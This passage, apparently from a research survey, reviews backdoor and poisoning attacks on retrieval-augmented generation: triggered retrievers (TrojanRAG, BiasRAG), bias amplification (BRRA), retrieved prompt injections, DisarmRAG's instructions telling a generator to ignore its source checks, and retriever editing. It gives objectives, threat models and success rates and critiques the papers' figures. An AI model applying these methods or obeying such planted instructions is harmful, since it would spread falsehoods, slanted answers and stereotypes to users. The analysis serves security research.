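The rerun also found that the effect on clean performance varied by dataset. Training TrojanRAG on Natural Questions raised NDCG@100 for clean retrieval on that dataset from 33.3% to 40.5%, but clean retrieval got worse on datasets outside the training data. The share of relevant passages that the retriever found in its top 100 fell from 70.6% to 63.2% on HotpotQA and from 67.1% to 60.1% on MS MARCO. Cheng and colleagues tested each attack on the kind of questions they had trained it on, which may explain why they sometimes saw clean performance improve. Dai and colleagues argue that the shift distinguishes the poisoned retriever from a clean one. It does show that somebody has retrained the model, but benign fine-tuning on Natural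 Questions might produce a similar pattern.

Two other triggered attacks, Phantom and the similar BadRAG, also fell short of their published results when *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested versions meant to stop the system from answering. The paper describes its reproductions as faithful. Attack success rates in the benchmark also dropped consistently when the corpus was expanded with more passages containing the correct answer. A backdoored retriever could counter this by filling the top-k with planted passages. But TrojanRAG's random mismatches give its retriever little training in ranking planted passages above correct answers, so its results may not carry over to a corpus with more good evidence.

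## Backdoors that produce biased answers about social groups

TrojanRAG aims for a specific answer to each triggered question, even when the question is about a social group. BiasRAG, by Bagwe and colleagues, instead aims for any answer that describes a chosen group, such as Jews or women, in stereotyped, toxic or derogatory terms when the query concerns that group and contains a trigger. The same trigger should not affect answers about other groups.

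### Why biased framing is hard to score

One published example is a request for a description of the comedian and singer Edie Adams. The answer lists her professions with or without the trigger, but the trigger adds clichés about wifely charm, copied almost word for word from planted text. A fact-checker would find little to correct, because the professions are right and charm is a matter of opinion. No particular phrase identifies a successful attack either, since another answer could convey the same stereotype in different words. A biographer might have written the same sentence without any attack, so a single answer is weak evidence, and a pattern across many answers is needed.

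Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, measured such a pattern without using any false claims. They planted accurate but one-sided passages on 210 controversial questions. When these passages made up an average of 18.9% of the documents on a topic, answers from all four generators they tested shifted towards the planted side. A separate language model labelled each answer $a_q$ as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1), and the score is the average over the set of valid answers $Q'$:

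$$\bar v=\frac{1}{|Q'|}\sum_{q\in Q'}v(a_q),\qquad v(a_q)\in\{-1,0,+1\}$$

They left out refusals and blocked answers because counting those as 0 would make a system that refuses to answer look balanced. The average can still miss bias, because one-sided answers in opposite directions cancel out.

Readers may not notice that an answer is slanted, even when it changes their minds. *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that had no trigger and wasn't aimed at social groups. The attack spread planted passages over many questions related to one topic. In the user study, 51% of participants moved towards the attacker's position, while over 85% either saw no manipulation or misidentified its target.

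Measuring the bias a backdoor causes also requires a clean system for comparison, because some of the bias may exist without the attack. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) changed demographic details in queries to unattacked systems and found fairness violations at the retrieval stage in 28.52% of cases. *No Free Lunch* (2024) found that retrieval could make a model's answers less fair even when the data was clean.

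### Training the query encoder

Bagwe and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes a useful-looking query encoder on a model-sharing site and watches the download counts. Once people have adopted it, the attacker plants passages through ordinary routes such as web crawlers, data vendors or uploads. The passage encoder is unchanged, so the altered query encoder should still work with an existing index.

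The backdoor has to respond to a combination of the trigger and the target group. Let $q$ be a query about that group, $q_t$ the same query with the trigger, and $b$ a word from a list associated with the intended bias. The passage encoder turns $b$ into a vector as if it were a very short passage. With $s$ now the plain dot product of two vectors, the loss for a triggered query is

$$\ell_T=-\log\frac{e^{s(q_t,b)}}{e^{s(q_t,b)}+e^{s(q_t,p^{+})}+\sum_j e^{s(q_t,p^{-}_j)}}$$

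The genuine passage $p^{+}$ appears only in the denominator, which makes it a mismatch. If $\pi_d$ is the share of the total that text $d$ currently takes, gradient descent moves the query vector in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial \ell_T}{\partial f_Q(q_t)}=f_P(b)-\sum_{d}\pi_d\,f_P(d)$$

where the sum covers every text in the denominator. Early in training, the genuine passage probably has most of the total, so the query moves away from it and towards the bias word.

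For the same query without the trigger, $\ell_C$ is a standard contrastive loss that treats the genuine passage as the match and adds the bias word to the mismatches. A third loss, $\ell_N$, trains the retriever to return the usual passages for triggered queries about other groups. Bagwe and colleagues leave bias words out of this loss because pushing triggered queries away from those words could weaken the attack on the target group.

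Adding up each loss over the training queries gives the full objective, which they minimize over the query encoder's weights $\eta_q$:

$$\min_{\eta_q}\;\mathcal{L}_T+\lambda_N\mathcal{L}_N+\lambda_C\mathcal{L}_C,\qquad \lambda_N,\lambda_C\in[0,1]$$

### Passages that carry the bias into the answer

None of these losses uses a planted passage. The encoder learns to place triggered queries near certain words, and a passage written later with those words should end up in the same area. The attacker can therefore write the passages long after releasing the encoder, whereas TrojanRAG needs them during training. Each passage also concerns the group in general, so it can serve many queries.

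The goal of the second phase is a passage that makes the final answers as biased as possible on average:

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{q\in X}S\big(F(q_t,R(q_t,\mathcal{D}\cup\{p\}),I)\big)$$

Here $X$ is a set of queries about the target group and $S$ scores the bias in an answer. The published formula has a minimum instead of a maximum, which must be a mistake, since a minimum would select the least biased answers.

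Bagwe and colleagues define $S$ differently for each kind of bias. For toxic and derogatory text, it averages how close each word in the answer is to the nearest word on a list. For question answering, it counts how often the answer names the target group. For stereotypes, with a word list $B$, it is

$$S(y)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\big|P(b\mid y)-P(b)\big|$$

which compares each word's frequency in the answer $y$ with its usual frequency. Because of the absolute value, an answer that avoids a stereotyped word can also raise the score.

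As with TrojanRAG, the stated objective covers the whole pipeline, but the search uses substitutes for it. The search scores candidate passages on similarity to the target queries and on fluency, so it isn't clear how much $S$ influenced the passages in the experiments.

### Results and clean performance

The main tests used DPR as the retriever and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the generator, and 5% of the retriever's training data was poisoned. The open-ended writing tests used BOLD, a set of prompts about people and social groups, and the question-answering tests used BBQ. An answer counted as biased if it contained any word from the relevant list. ASR here is the share of biased answers from the attacked system minus the share from a clean one.

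| Task | Target group, with trigger | Other groups, with trigger | Target group, no trigger | Accuracy, clean system | Accuracy, BiasRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing (BOLD) | 90.1% | 6.9% | 22.0% | 85.4% | 83.2% |
| Questions (BBQ) | 75.1% | 12.7% | 15.2% | 78.9% | 71.1% |

The target groups were Jews, women, elderly people and African Americans. Across types of bias, the ASR was 84–89% for Jews and 68–78% for the other three groups. It also varied by generator, from 64% with GPT-2 to 85% with LLaMA-2.

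Clean performance fell by more than Bagwe and colleagues claim. They put the utility loss at under 0.6%, but accuracy fell by 2.2 points on BOLD, 7.8 on BBQ and 7–9 on two other fairness datasets. On queries about religion, the retriever's clean top-5 accuracy fell from 90.2% to 82.2%. Even without the trigger, listed words became 22 points more common in BOLD answers about the target group, which an ordinary fairness audit might detect.

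The scoring rule is a bigger problem. The stereotype list has hundreds of words, including "honest", "intelligent" and "religious", so a neutral sentence about a religious community could easily contain one. Subtracting the clean system's rate corrects for words that would have appeared anyway, but a planted passage can introduce other words from the list without making the answer prejudiced. Bagwe and colleagues did not have people judge the answers, and they acknowledge that human ratings would make the findings more reliable.

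The word lists seem to have flagged some answers that the planted passages did not influence. For religion, a planted passage reached the top five for 73.5% of triggered queries, yet the ASR was 83–89%. If both figures describe the same queries, at least 9 to 15% of triggered answers contained a listed word without a planted passage in the top five. The altered encoder may have retrieved other passages containing those words, or the generator may have used them for unrelated reasons.

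### Removing one phase

The ablation on the writing task compares the full attack with versions that lack one phase.

| Version | ASR with trigger | ASR without trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passages only | 59.2% | 49.3% | 9.9 points |
| Altered encoder only | 61.3% | 54.1% | 7.2 points |
| Both | 90.1% | 22.0% | 68.0 points |

The text of the paper gives 93.4% for the full attack, but the tables consistently show 90.1%.

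Bagwe and colleagues call the phases "synergistic rather than additive". The triggered results alone are weak evidence for this. If each phase independently produced a biased answer at its own rate, the two together would reach

$$1-(1-0.592)(1-0.613)\approx 0.84$$

so the observed 90% is only about six points higher. The striking change is in selectivity. Either phase alone produced nearly as much bias without the trigger as with it, while the combination made the trigger matter.

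Coordination should have this effect, but the change in untriggered ASR is hard to explain. It was 54% with the altered encoder alone. Planting biased passages lowered it to 22%, even though the encoder's training was the same and the corpus contained more biased text. The paper does not explain the drop.

The untriggered measure is confusing. Bagwe and colleagues label it "clean accuracy" but treat lower values as better. For BiasRAG it must measure bias, since an accuracy of 22% would contradict the 83% reported elsewhere. But their adapted version of PoisonedRAG scored 13.8% with the trigger and 87.7% without it. PoisonedRAG has no trigger, so a meaningless extra token should have made little difference. The 87.7% looks more like accuracy, in which case the attacks' untriggered scores can't be meaningfully compared.

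They also tried a simple combination of TrojanRAG and untargeted planted passages, which reached 24.7% with the trigger, compared with 24.6% for their adapted TrojanRAG alone. Adding passages that don't fit the encoder's associations therefore made almost no difference, but we can't tell from one weak pairing how well-designed separate attacks would perform together.

The durability results have a similar gap. After 10 and 20 steps of further training, the ASR was 59% and 60%. The paper gives the starting point as 59.2%, which is the score for planted passages alone. It uses the same figure as the undefended baseline in its tests of defences. It is unclear whether those tests included the full attack.

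### Amplifying bias without a trigger

*Bias Amplification in RAG* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) plants passages in the corpus without changing the weights of the retriever or the generator. Its Bias Retrieval and Reward Attack (BRRA) trains a separate text generator to write these passages, rewarding those that are credible, appear authoritative and make the victim's language model more likely to pick the biased answer. When the system gives a biased answer, the attacker writes a new passage based on it and adds that to the corpus to make later biased answers more likely.

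BRRA also changes the stored vectors of its passages. It takes the part of a passage vector $h$ that lies along the query vector and adds $\lambda$ times that part back to $h$. If the cosine between the two was $c$, it becomes

$$c'=\frac{(1+\lambda)\,c}{\sqrt{(1+\lambda)^2c^2+1-c^2}}$$

With $\lambda=1$, a cosine of 0.6 rises to 0.83. In their survey, Tran and colleagues list only BRRA and BiasRAG as attacks on fairness in RAG, and they describe BRRA as largely black-box. Its access to the language model is black-box, but it rewrites vectors in the victim's database, which an attacker who can only submit documents can't do. BRRA also puts its passages first in the index and controls how the prompt presents them.

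The vector change may not have been necessary. In tests on StereoSet, a dataset of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentence completions, BM25 returned a planted passage for every query, even though it matches words and uses no vectors. Wang and colleagues credit the vector change for this result too, but the wording of the passages must have been the main cause. They did not test BRRA without the feedback loop, so the loop's contribution is unknown.

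In these experiments, the generator chose from fixed options, and the score was the share of stereotyped choices. On StereoSet questions about age, that share rose from 20% to 90% for Llama-3-8B and from 5% to 50% for Qwen-2.5-32B. Because ratios exaggerate changes from a low starting point, Qwen's result is a tenfold "amplification" and Llama's only 4.5-fold, even though Llama's share rose by 70 percentage points and Qwen's by 45.

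Small test sets make the problem worse. For GPT-4o mini on favourable questions about gender, disparate impact, the ratio between two groups' rates of being chosen, rose from 1 to 12, and the difference between the rates rose from 0 to 0.73. Choosing one group 12 times and the other once in a set of 15 questions would give these figures, and many of the other BBQ results are multiples of one fifteenth. In that case, one more answer for the disadvantaged group would have halved the ratio to 6.

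The fairness measures can also give conflicting results. Wang and colleagues combine the ratio and the difference into one fairness score. For Llama on age questions, this score improved slightly, from 0.842 to 0.855, while stereotyped choices more than quadrupled. In their comparison on gender questions, BRRA produced stereotyped choices 80% of the time, prompt injection 74–75% and ordinary corpus poisoning 50–57%. In a set of 15 questions, one answer changes the rate by 6.7 percentage points, which is more than BRRA's lead over prompt injection.

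BRRA's 80% and BiasRAG's 75% both come from BBQ, but they aren't comparable because one is the share of stereotyped choices and the other is an increase over a clean system. The two papers also use different retrievers and generators, and some of the groups they test differ. BRRA's race questions concern Asian people, while BiasRAG's concern African Americans.

BiasRAG requires the victim to install an altered encoder, while BRRA requires control over the corpus, its stored vectors and the prompt. BRRA's bias can appear whenever someone asks a relevant question, whereas BiasRAG's is meant to appear only when a trigger is present. BRRA's results support one finding from BiasRAG's ablation, that planted passages can shift answers substantially without a backdoored encoder. But BRRA's experiments include no triggered condition, so they don't show whether altering the encoder makes the bias selective.

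## Retrieved instructions that override a model's checks on its sources

A planted passage can also contain a command for the generator. Language models often follow a command in their prompt even when it came from a retrieved document. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In a RAG system, the attacker still needs the retriever to return the command. This is harder than getting it to return a false or slanted passage, because a general command has little in common with any particular question.

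### One instruction for a whole topic

Clop and Teglia (2024), in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, trained a backdoored retriever to return a single instruction passage whenever a question concerned a chosen topic. Ordinary users would trigger the backdoor just by asking about that topic. In one version, the topic was Alzheimer's disease and the instruction was to add a potentially harmful link to the response. In the other, the topic was nutrition and the instruction was to advertise a food delivery service with a coupon code. An attack succeeded if the link or the code appeared in the generator's response.

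The attacker in this design publishes a corpus that contains the instruction passage, along with a fine-tuning dataset that pairs questions on the topic with that passage and other questions with genuine passages. The victim then does the training, using the standard contrastive loss and updating only the query encoder, so the attacker needs no access to the model. Because this training is enough to get the passage retrieved, the attacker can focus its text on commanding the generator.

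The poisoned data improved ordinary retrieval as much as clean data did. On NFCorpus, a collection of 3,633 medical documents, the share of relevant passages in the top five rose from 33% to 40% in both cases, so a developer who checked only that figure would not notice the poisoning.

For comparison, Clop and Teglia also tested corpus poisoning, in which they left the retriever unchanged and planted a small set of passages that ChatGPT had written to match the topic, each containing an instruction. The table gives the results when the system retrieved ten passages, with corpus poisoning first and the backdoor second in each pair of figures.

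| Topic and corpus | Instruction in top 10 | ASR, Llama-3-8B | ASR, Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, NFCorpus | 95% / 100% | 95% / 95% | 19% / 17% |
| Alzheimer's, HotpotQA | 78% / 99% | 78% / 100% | 39% / 62% |
| Nutrition, NFCorpus | 37% / 97% | 37% / 96% | 22% / 71% |
| Nutrition, HotpotQA | 33% / 100% | 33% / 100% | 33% / 88% |

Llama-3 followed the retrieved instruction almost every time, so its success rates match the retrieval rates. For this model, the backdoor helped only by improving retrieval, and how much it helped depended on the topic. Questions about Alzheimer's nearly always contain that word, which makes planted passages easy to match. Nutrition questions share no single keyword, and the backdoor roughly tripled the success rate on them.

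With Vicuna, the backdoored retriever always returned the instruction for Alzheimer's questions in NFCorpus, but the attack succeeded only 17% of the time, slightly less often than corpus poisoning did. With three retrieved passages instead of ten, it succeeded 75% of the time. The additional passages seem to have weakened the instruction's effect.

Clop and Teglia had also tested the generators separately, by inserting instructions at different positions among the retrieved passages. The attack worked even less often on Vicuna in those tests, with a highest success rate of 27%, compared with 91% for Llama-3. They suggest that the end-to-end rates were higher because the instructions suited the topic. For example, a link described as being about Alzheimer's looks natural in an answer about Alzheimer's. They didn't test the attack against any defences, and all three generators had only 7 or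 8 billion parameters.

### How checking sources weakens false passages

DisarmRAG, which Dai and colleagues published in August 2025 and later revised for the 2026 CCS security conference, uses an instruction for another purpose. Dai and colleagues observed that false passages often fail even after the retriever returns them. A generator may reject a retrieved claim that conflicts with what it already knows. They call this self-correction, and ordinary wording in the system prompt can encourage it.

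One study identified three common requests from research papers and public prompt collections: to keep the answer short, to check the passages for false information, and to use real-world knowledge. It then tested five corpus attacks against five models under every combination of these requests. The study reports that the average attack success rate fell from 82.3% in the conditions most favourable to the attacker to 22.3% in the least favourable.

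The two averages don't seem to cover the same attacks. In the detailed results, 82.3% is the average for the three strongest attacks (GASLITE and two versions of PoisonedRAG) when the system asked only for a short answer. With both checks and no limit on length, those attacks averaged 26.1%. The average across all five attacks also fell steeply, from 73.6% to 22.9%.

| Standing instructions | Average ASR of the three strongest attacks |
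|---|---|
| Short answer only | 82.3% |
| None of the three requests | 60.9% |
| Short answer and both checks | 35.2% |
| Both checks, no limit on length | 26.1% |

A request for a short answer therefore helped the attacker, perhaps because it left the model no room to discuss a conflict between the passages and its own knowledge. Dropping that request accounts for about 21 points of the 56-point difference between the first and last rows, and the checks account for the rest.

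The checks also worked better for some models than others. Under the most protective instructions, the three attacks still succeeded against GPT-4o mini 33–47% of the time, compared with 17–30% for the other four models. Self-correction can only work when the model has relevant information to draw on. The test questions mostly concerned public facts, but a model without a company's real support address has nothing to compare a fraudulent one with.

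Self-correction is also the reason for the stricter scoring rule from the TrojanRAG rerun, which Dai and colleagues use throughout. A model that rejects a false claim often repeats it, so a response that also gives the correct answer doesn't count as a successful attack. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) also separate mentioning the attacker's answer from endorsing it, and they found that the choice of criterion can change which defence ranks best.

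The stricter rule can also miss successful attacks. *DenialRAG* (2026) describes an attack that plants a single passage naming the correct answer and denying it. A model that accepted the passage and repeated the denial would mention both answers, so the rule would count the attack as a failure.

Corpus poisoning can still succeed against models that check their sources. *ADMIT* (2025) describes an attack on fact-checking systems that repeatedly refines its planted passages against a stand-in for the system's verification step. Its average attack success rate was 86%, even though it targets cases in which the system also retrieves credible evidence. This suggests that better-written passages can recover some of the success that checks take away, although contradicting a retrieved source differs somewhat from contradicting the model's own knowledge. In the *DenialRAG* experiments, which covered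 eight models from four vendors, the most effective attack depended heavily on the model.

### Why rewording the instruction is a poor solution

DisarmRAG keeps the false passages and adds a passage with instructions for the generator to ignore the checks. Dai and colleagues chose the wording of these instructions by testing candidates against varied defensive prompts and keeping the ones that worked most often.

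To get such an instruction retrieved, an attacker could add tokens (words or word fragments) that move the passage's vector closer to the question's. Dai and colleagues derive a limit on this approach. To raise the similarity from $s_0$ to $s^{*}$, the attacker needs at least

$$K\ge\frac{s^{*}-s_0}{\kappa B\mu_{\max}}$$

tokens. Here $B$ is the maximum length of a token's vector, $\mu_{\max}$ measures how strongly the passage's vector responds to a token in the most sensitive position, and $\kappa$ measures how closely the available tokens line up with the ideal direction. Their product is the most that one token can contribute. If that were 0.02, raising the similarity from 0.1 to 0.9 would take at least 40 tokens. The formula alone can't establish that the text must be long, because the answer depends on the size of those constants in a real encoder.

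The table compares DisarmRAG's edit to the retriever with two ways of changing the instruction's text. HotFlip swaps a limited number of tokens in the instruction, and GASLITE adds an optimized sequence to it. The experiments use questions from Natural Questions, with GPT-4o mini as the generator.

| How the attacker gets the instruction retrieved | Instruction in top 5 | Perplexity | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
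| HotFlip | 34% | 163 | 54% |
| GASLITE | 100% | 2,818 | 83% |
| Edited retriever | 100% | 36 | 94% |

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, here GPT-2. A value of 36 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about each token was equivalent to a choice among 36 equally likely tokens. HotFlip left the text less strange than GASLITE did, but the retriever returned the instruction only about a third of the time. GASLITE's version always reached the top five, but its text was so unnatural that a simple fluency filter removed it.

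### Linking a question to an instruction inside the retriever

DisarmRAG instead leaves the instruction readable and changes the retriever's weights. Dai and colleagues borrow a technique from model editing, a field that tries to correct single facts in a language model without retraining it. They train a small additional network, the editor, on 100 examples. For a new pair of question and instruction, the editor takes the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use and turns it into a single change to the weights. For a weight matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, that change has the form

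$$\Delta W=UV^{\top},\qquad U\in\mathbb{R}^{m\times r},\quad V\in\mathbb{R}^{n\times r}$$

where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $m$ and $n$. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but a rank-4 change to it needs only 6,144 numbers. The low rank also helps to confine the effect. When an input $x$ reaches the layer, the edit adds $U(V^{\top}x)$ to the output, which is zero if $x$ is at right angles to every column of $V$.

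The editor learns from a loss that links one question $q$ to one instruction $i$. Each training example also includes another question $q'$ and a harmless instruction $i'$. With $s$ for the dot product of two vectors, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{ct}=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,i)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,i)/\tau}+e^{s(q,i')/\tau}}-\log\frac{e^{s(q,i)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,i)/\tau}+e^{s(q',i)/\tau}}$$

The first term falls as the chosen question moves closer to the attacker's instruction than to the harmless one. The second falls as the attacker's instruction moves closer to the chosen question than to the other question. Without the second term, the easiest solution might be an instruction that is retrieved for every question.

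A regularizer then penalizes changes to the vectors of both questions. If $f$ is the encoder before the edit and $\tilde f$ the encoder after it, and their output vectors have length 1, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{reg}=\big(1-f(q)\cdot\tilde f(q)\big)+\big(1-f(q')\cdot\tilde f(q')\big)$$

and the editor minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{ct}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{reg}$.

Since the regularizer holds the chosen question near its original position, most of the movement has to be in the instruction's vector. This has no downside for the attacker, because no user is searching for the instruction. The regularizer also keeps the question close to the false passages, which contain its wording. That probably explains why the edited retriever could return both the instruction and the false passages. On Natural Questions, the instruction ranked first every time, and false passages filled nearly all of the other four places.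 When Dai and colleagues trained TrojanRAG to return both, the false passages had crowded out the instruction.

For this attack, the victim must index the documents with the altered retriever, because the instruction's own vector has to change. Anyone setting up a new system would do this anyway. BiasRAG altered only the query encoder, so it could work with an existing index.

Removing the regularizer badly damaged normal retrieval. On Natural Questions, Recall@100, the share of relevant passages in the retriever's top 100 results, fell 67 points from 77%, compared with a drop of about one point with the regularizer.

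Dai and colleagues describe the other question $q'$ as similar in meaning to the chosen one, but their published example pairs a question about a television series with one about photosynthesis. Training against questions similar in meaning would teach the retriever not to return the instruction when a user rephrased the chosen question. But reworded versions of the chosen questions retrieved the instruction at least 99% of the time.

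### Success rates across models and retrievers

The main tests used Contriever as the retriever, 100 questions from each of three datasets, five retrieved passages per question, and the most effective defensive prompt Dai and colleagues found. Each pair in the table gives the ASR of the best of three corpus attacks (GASLITE and the two versions of PoisonedRAG), then the ASR of DisarmRAG.

| Generator | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
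|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 48.3% / 94.0% | 59.0% / 84.3% | 43.3% / 86.8% |
| Qwen-Max | 32.3% / 80.3% | 55.7% / 89.3% | 38.3% / 72.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 25.7% / 82.0% | 48.3% / 81.0% | 30.0% / 76.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31.3% / 94.8% | 49.7% / 89.0% | 35.3% / 81.7% |
| QwQ | 30.5% / 93.0% | 44.0% / 84.7% | 35.0% / 81.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.3% / 90.7% | 29.7% / 82.0% | 22.7% / 69.0% |

The reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and QwQ, which work through a problem at length before answering, rejected false passages more often than GPT-4o mini did. On Natural Questions, however, DisarmRAG succeeded about as often against them as against GPT-4o mini. GPT-OSS-120B resisted the corpus attacks best but still gave the attacker's answer 91% of the time under DisarmRAG. The ability to detect false claims evidently gave these models little protection against an instruction to stop checking for them.

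Results were somewhat lower with a second retriever, a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO. The ASR there ranged from 65% to 93% across the six generators and three datasets, and the instruction reached the top five for at least 96% of questions.

Changing the standing instructions made little difference to DisarmRAG. With GPT-4o mini, it succeeded 94% of the time when the system made none of the three requests and 92% when the system made all three. Under the same change, the white-box version of PoisonedRAG, which tunes its text using the retriever's parameters, fell from 79% to 49%. Against five defensive prompts, DisarmRAG succeeded between 79% and 93% of the time on the four generators tested. But the same search produced both those prompts and the attack's instruction, so the two were not independent.

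Retrieving more passages weakened the attack. When the system retrieved ten passages for each question, twice the number of false ones, the attack success rate was still above 70% for GPT-4o mini but dropped to about 60% for Qwen-Max.

The figures in the table come from a setup that favors the attacker. Dai and colleagues edited the retriever separately for each question, so the 94% is the success rate across 100 retrievers with one target each. An attacker who uploads a single poisoned retriever would want it to cover many questions, and the success rate falls as the number of questions grows, to 78% for 25 questions on Natural Questions.

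This limit exists because DisarmRAG responds to particular questions, whereas a TrojanRAG trigger is a reusable word or phrase. Users activate DisarmRAG by asking one of those questions, without any special wording, and nobody can activate it by typing a common phrase. But the attacker has to guess in advance what people will ask.

The loss in clean retrieval performance also depends on the number of targets. Dai and colleagues tested a single edit on 13 datasets from BEIR, a standard collection of retrieval tests. Recall@100 fell by at most 1.2 points, and NDCG@100 fell by 1.5 on one fact-checking dataset, although they put the effect at under 1%. A developer would have trouble noticing changes of that size, but could more easily spot the larger loss on HotpotQA with 25 target questions.

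### How much the edit adds to the instruction

DisarmRAG gives the generator a new kind of passage and alters the retriever to deliver it. The GASLITE result in the earlier comparison helps separate the effects of these two changes. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o mini, false passages alone succeeded at most 48% of the time. Adding the instruction through tuned text, with the retriever unaltered, raised this to 83%, and editing the retriever raised it to 94%. Most of the gain in ASR therefore came from the instruction, while the edit added 11 points and kept the instruction readable.

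The HotFlip result fits the same account. Its instruction reached the top five in 34% of cases. Suppose the attack succeeds 83% of the time when the instruction is there, as with GASLITE, and 39% of the time when it is missing, as with the black-box version of PoisonedRAG. The expected success rate is then

$$0.34\times0.83+0.66\times0.39\approx0.54$$

which is the figure that Dai and colleagues measured.

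They also trained retrievers with an ordinary contrastive loss, using the chosen questions themselves as triggers. A retriever trained to return only false passages gave an ASR of 41%, while one trained to return the instruction as well gave 85%. This comparison best isolates the instruction's effect because the training method was the same in both cases. TrojanRAG did worse in these tests, reaching at most 65%.

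The edit's success rate was only nine points higher than ordinary training's, and with 100 questions, some of that gap could be due to chance. Ordinary training had much larger side effects. It lowered Recall@100 by 12 points on Natural Questions, 21 on HotpotQA and 10 on MS MARCO, while the edit lowered it by 1.2 points or less. The edit therefore helps an attacker more by making the backdoor harder to notice than by raising its success rate.

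An instruction that reaches the generator must still be persuasive. The one in DisarmRAG has four parts, and Dai and colleagues removed them one at a time. The attack success rate dropped from 94% to between 46% and 89% for GPT-4o mini, depending on the missing part, and from 84% to as low as 25% for DeepSeek V3. Only one of the removals affected QwQ, lowering its rate from 93% to 53%. The models evidently respond to different parts of the instruction, so an attacker who can't query the victim's model can't be sure that a shorter one would work.

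### Editing a retriever to promote false passages

CareAttack, which Liu and colleagues published in June 2026, also edits a retriever, but it promotes false passages and uses no instruction. It also needs no trained editor, because it calculates the change to the weights directly. For a single question, let $k$ be the vector that enters a layer when the encoder reads the question, and let $r$ be the change in the layer's output that would move the question towards the malicious passages and away from competing ones. The edit is

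$$\Delta W=\frac{r\,k^{\top}}{\lVert k\rVert^{2}+\lambda}$$

When $\lambda$ is small, $\Delta W$ maps $k$ almost exactly to $r$, and an input orthogonal to $k$ produces no change. DisarmRAG mostly moves the instruction's embedding toward the question's, whereas CareAttack moves the question's embedding toward those of the passages.

In its main form, the attack changes 1.58% of the retriever's parameters. Calculating the edit for 100 questions took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor. Liu and colleagues then adjust the edited weights to restore normal results for other questions. They measure side effects by the change in the average number of correct passages in the top five, so gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

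Unlike the TrojanRAG study, their experiments compare results before and after the change to the retriever, with the same planted passages in the corpus. The table shows how often the answer contained the attacker's false claim.

| Dataset | Original retriever, LLaMA-7B | Edited retriever, LLaMA-7B | Original retriever, Mistral-7B | Edited retriever, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 76% | 81% | 94% | 96% |
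| Natural Questions | 62% | 86% | 73% | 98% |
| MS MARCO | 29% | 78% | 47% | 93% |

The edit helped more when the original retriever returned fewer malicious passages in its top five. On HotpotQA, where malicious passages already filled most of those places, the edit added two to five points to the success rate. On MS MARCO, where they filled fewer than two on average, it added 46 to 49 points.

These rates would probably be lower in a system that checks its sources. Liu and colleagues asked the generators for a concise response, and they describe no instruction to verify the passages. Corpus attacks in the DisarmRAG study did best with that same request for concision. Liu and colleagues also counted any answer that contained the false claim as a success. CareAttack improves retrieval, but in the TrojanRAG rerun the attack failed more than half the time, even with perfect retrieval of false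 passages, once the generator had instructions to check them.

A retriever's new owner may also retrain it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their edited retriever on harmless data that excluded the target questions, and the malicious passages kept most of their advantage. The average number of malicious passages in the top five fell from 4.93 to 4.80 on Natural Questions and from 4.84 to 4.29 on MS MARCO. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small additions to selected weights, in this case in the encoder's attention layers. The edit is in other layers, which the fine-tuning did not change. Full fine-tuning would also update the edited weights, so it might remove more of the attack.

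## Backdoors in the generator's prompt or weights

An attacker can also leave the retriever alone and alter the generator's side of the system. The generator reads a prompt along with the retrieved passages, so a changed prompt can affect how it uses them. With more access, an attacker can fine-tune the generator itself. Yang Jiao, Xiaodong Wang and Kai Yang took the first route in *PR-Attack*, which they published in April 2025 and presented at that year's SIGIR conference on information retrieval. (Yang Jiao is not the Jiao who led the BALD-RAG study of driving models.)

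### One planted passage and a trigger in the prompt

Their example is a question about what caused an earthquake. The attacker plants a passage in advance to support the answer "nuclear testing", but the system normally still answers that tectonic plates moved. Shortly after an earthquake, when rumours spread fastest, the attacker activates a trigger in the prompt, and the answer changes to nuclear testing.

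The trigger in *PR-Attack* is a rare token, as in some versions of TrojanRAG. A TrojanRAG trigger changes which passages the retriever returns, but in *PR-Attack* the retriever searches with the question alone, so it returns the same passages with or without the trigger. If the planted passage ranks high enough, the generator sees it every time. The prompt therefore has to make the generator ignore the passage unless the trigger is present.

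### Soft prompts

A language model first converts each input token into a vector, normally by looking it up in a fixed table with one row per token. A soft prompt is a set of extra vectors that needn't match any row of the table. Training adjusts these vectors by gradient descent and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Jiao, Wang and Yang use a soft prompt of 15 vectors. In Llama-2 7B, each vector has 4,096 entries, so the prompt has 61,440 trainable numbers, compared with the model's roughly 7 billion weights. Gradient descent can make small changes to all the prompt's numbers at once, which is impossible with written words.

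Researchers had put backdoors in soft prompts before *PR-Attack*. In *BadPrompt* (2022), the attacker is a malicious service provider. A customer uploads a few training examples and gets back a model with a trained soft prompt. The model then assigns the attacker's chosen label whenever the input contains a trigger. *PR-Attack* applies the idea to open-ended answers and adds the planted passages.

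### The two-level problem

The attacker has a list of $M$ target questions $q_i$, each with a correct answer $y_i$ and a false one $y_i^{*}$. One planted passage $p_i^{*}$ goes with each question. The ideal objective would count how often the generator gives the false answer with the trigger and the correct one without it. Like TrojanRAG's count, this has no usable gradient, so Jiao, Wang and Yang replace it with the probabilities that the generator assigns to the two answers. With $t$ for the trigger and $\phi$ for the soft prompt, the attacker solves

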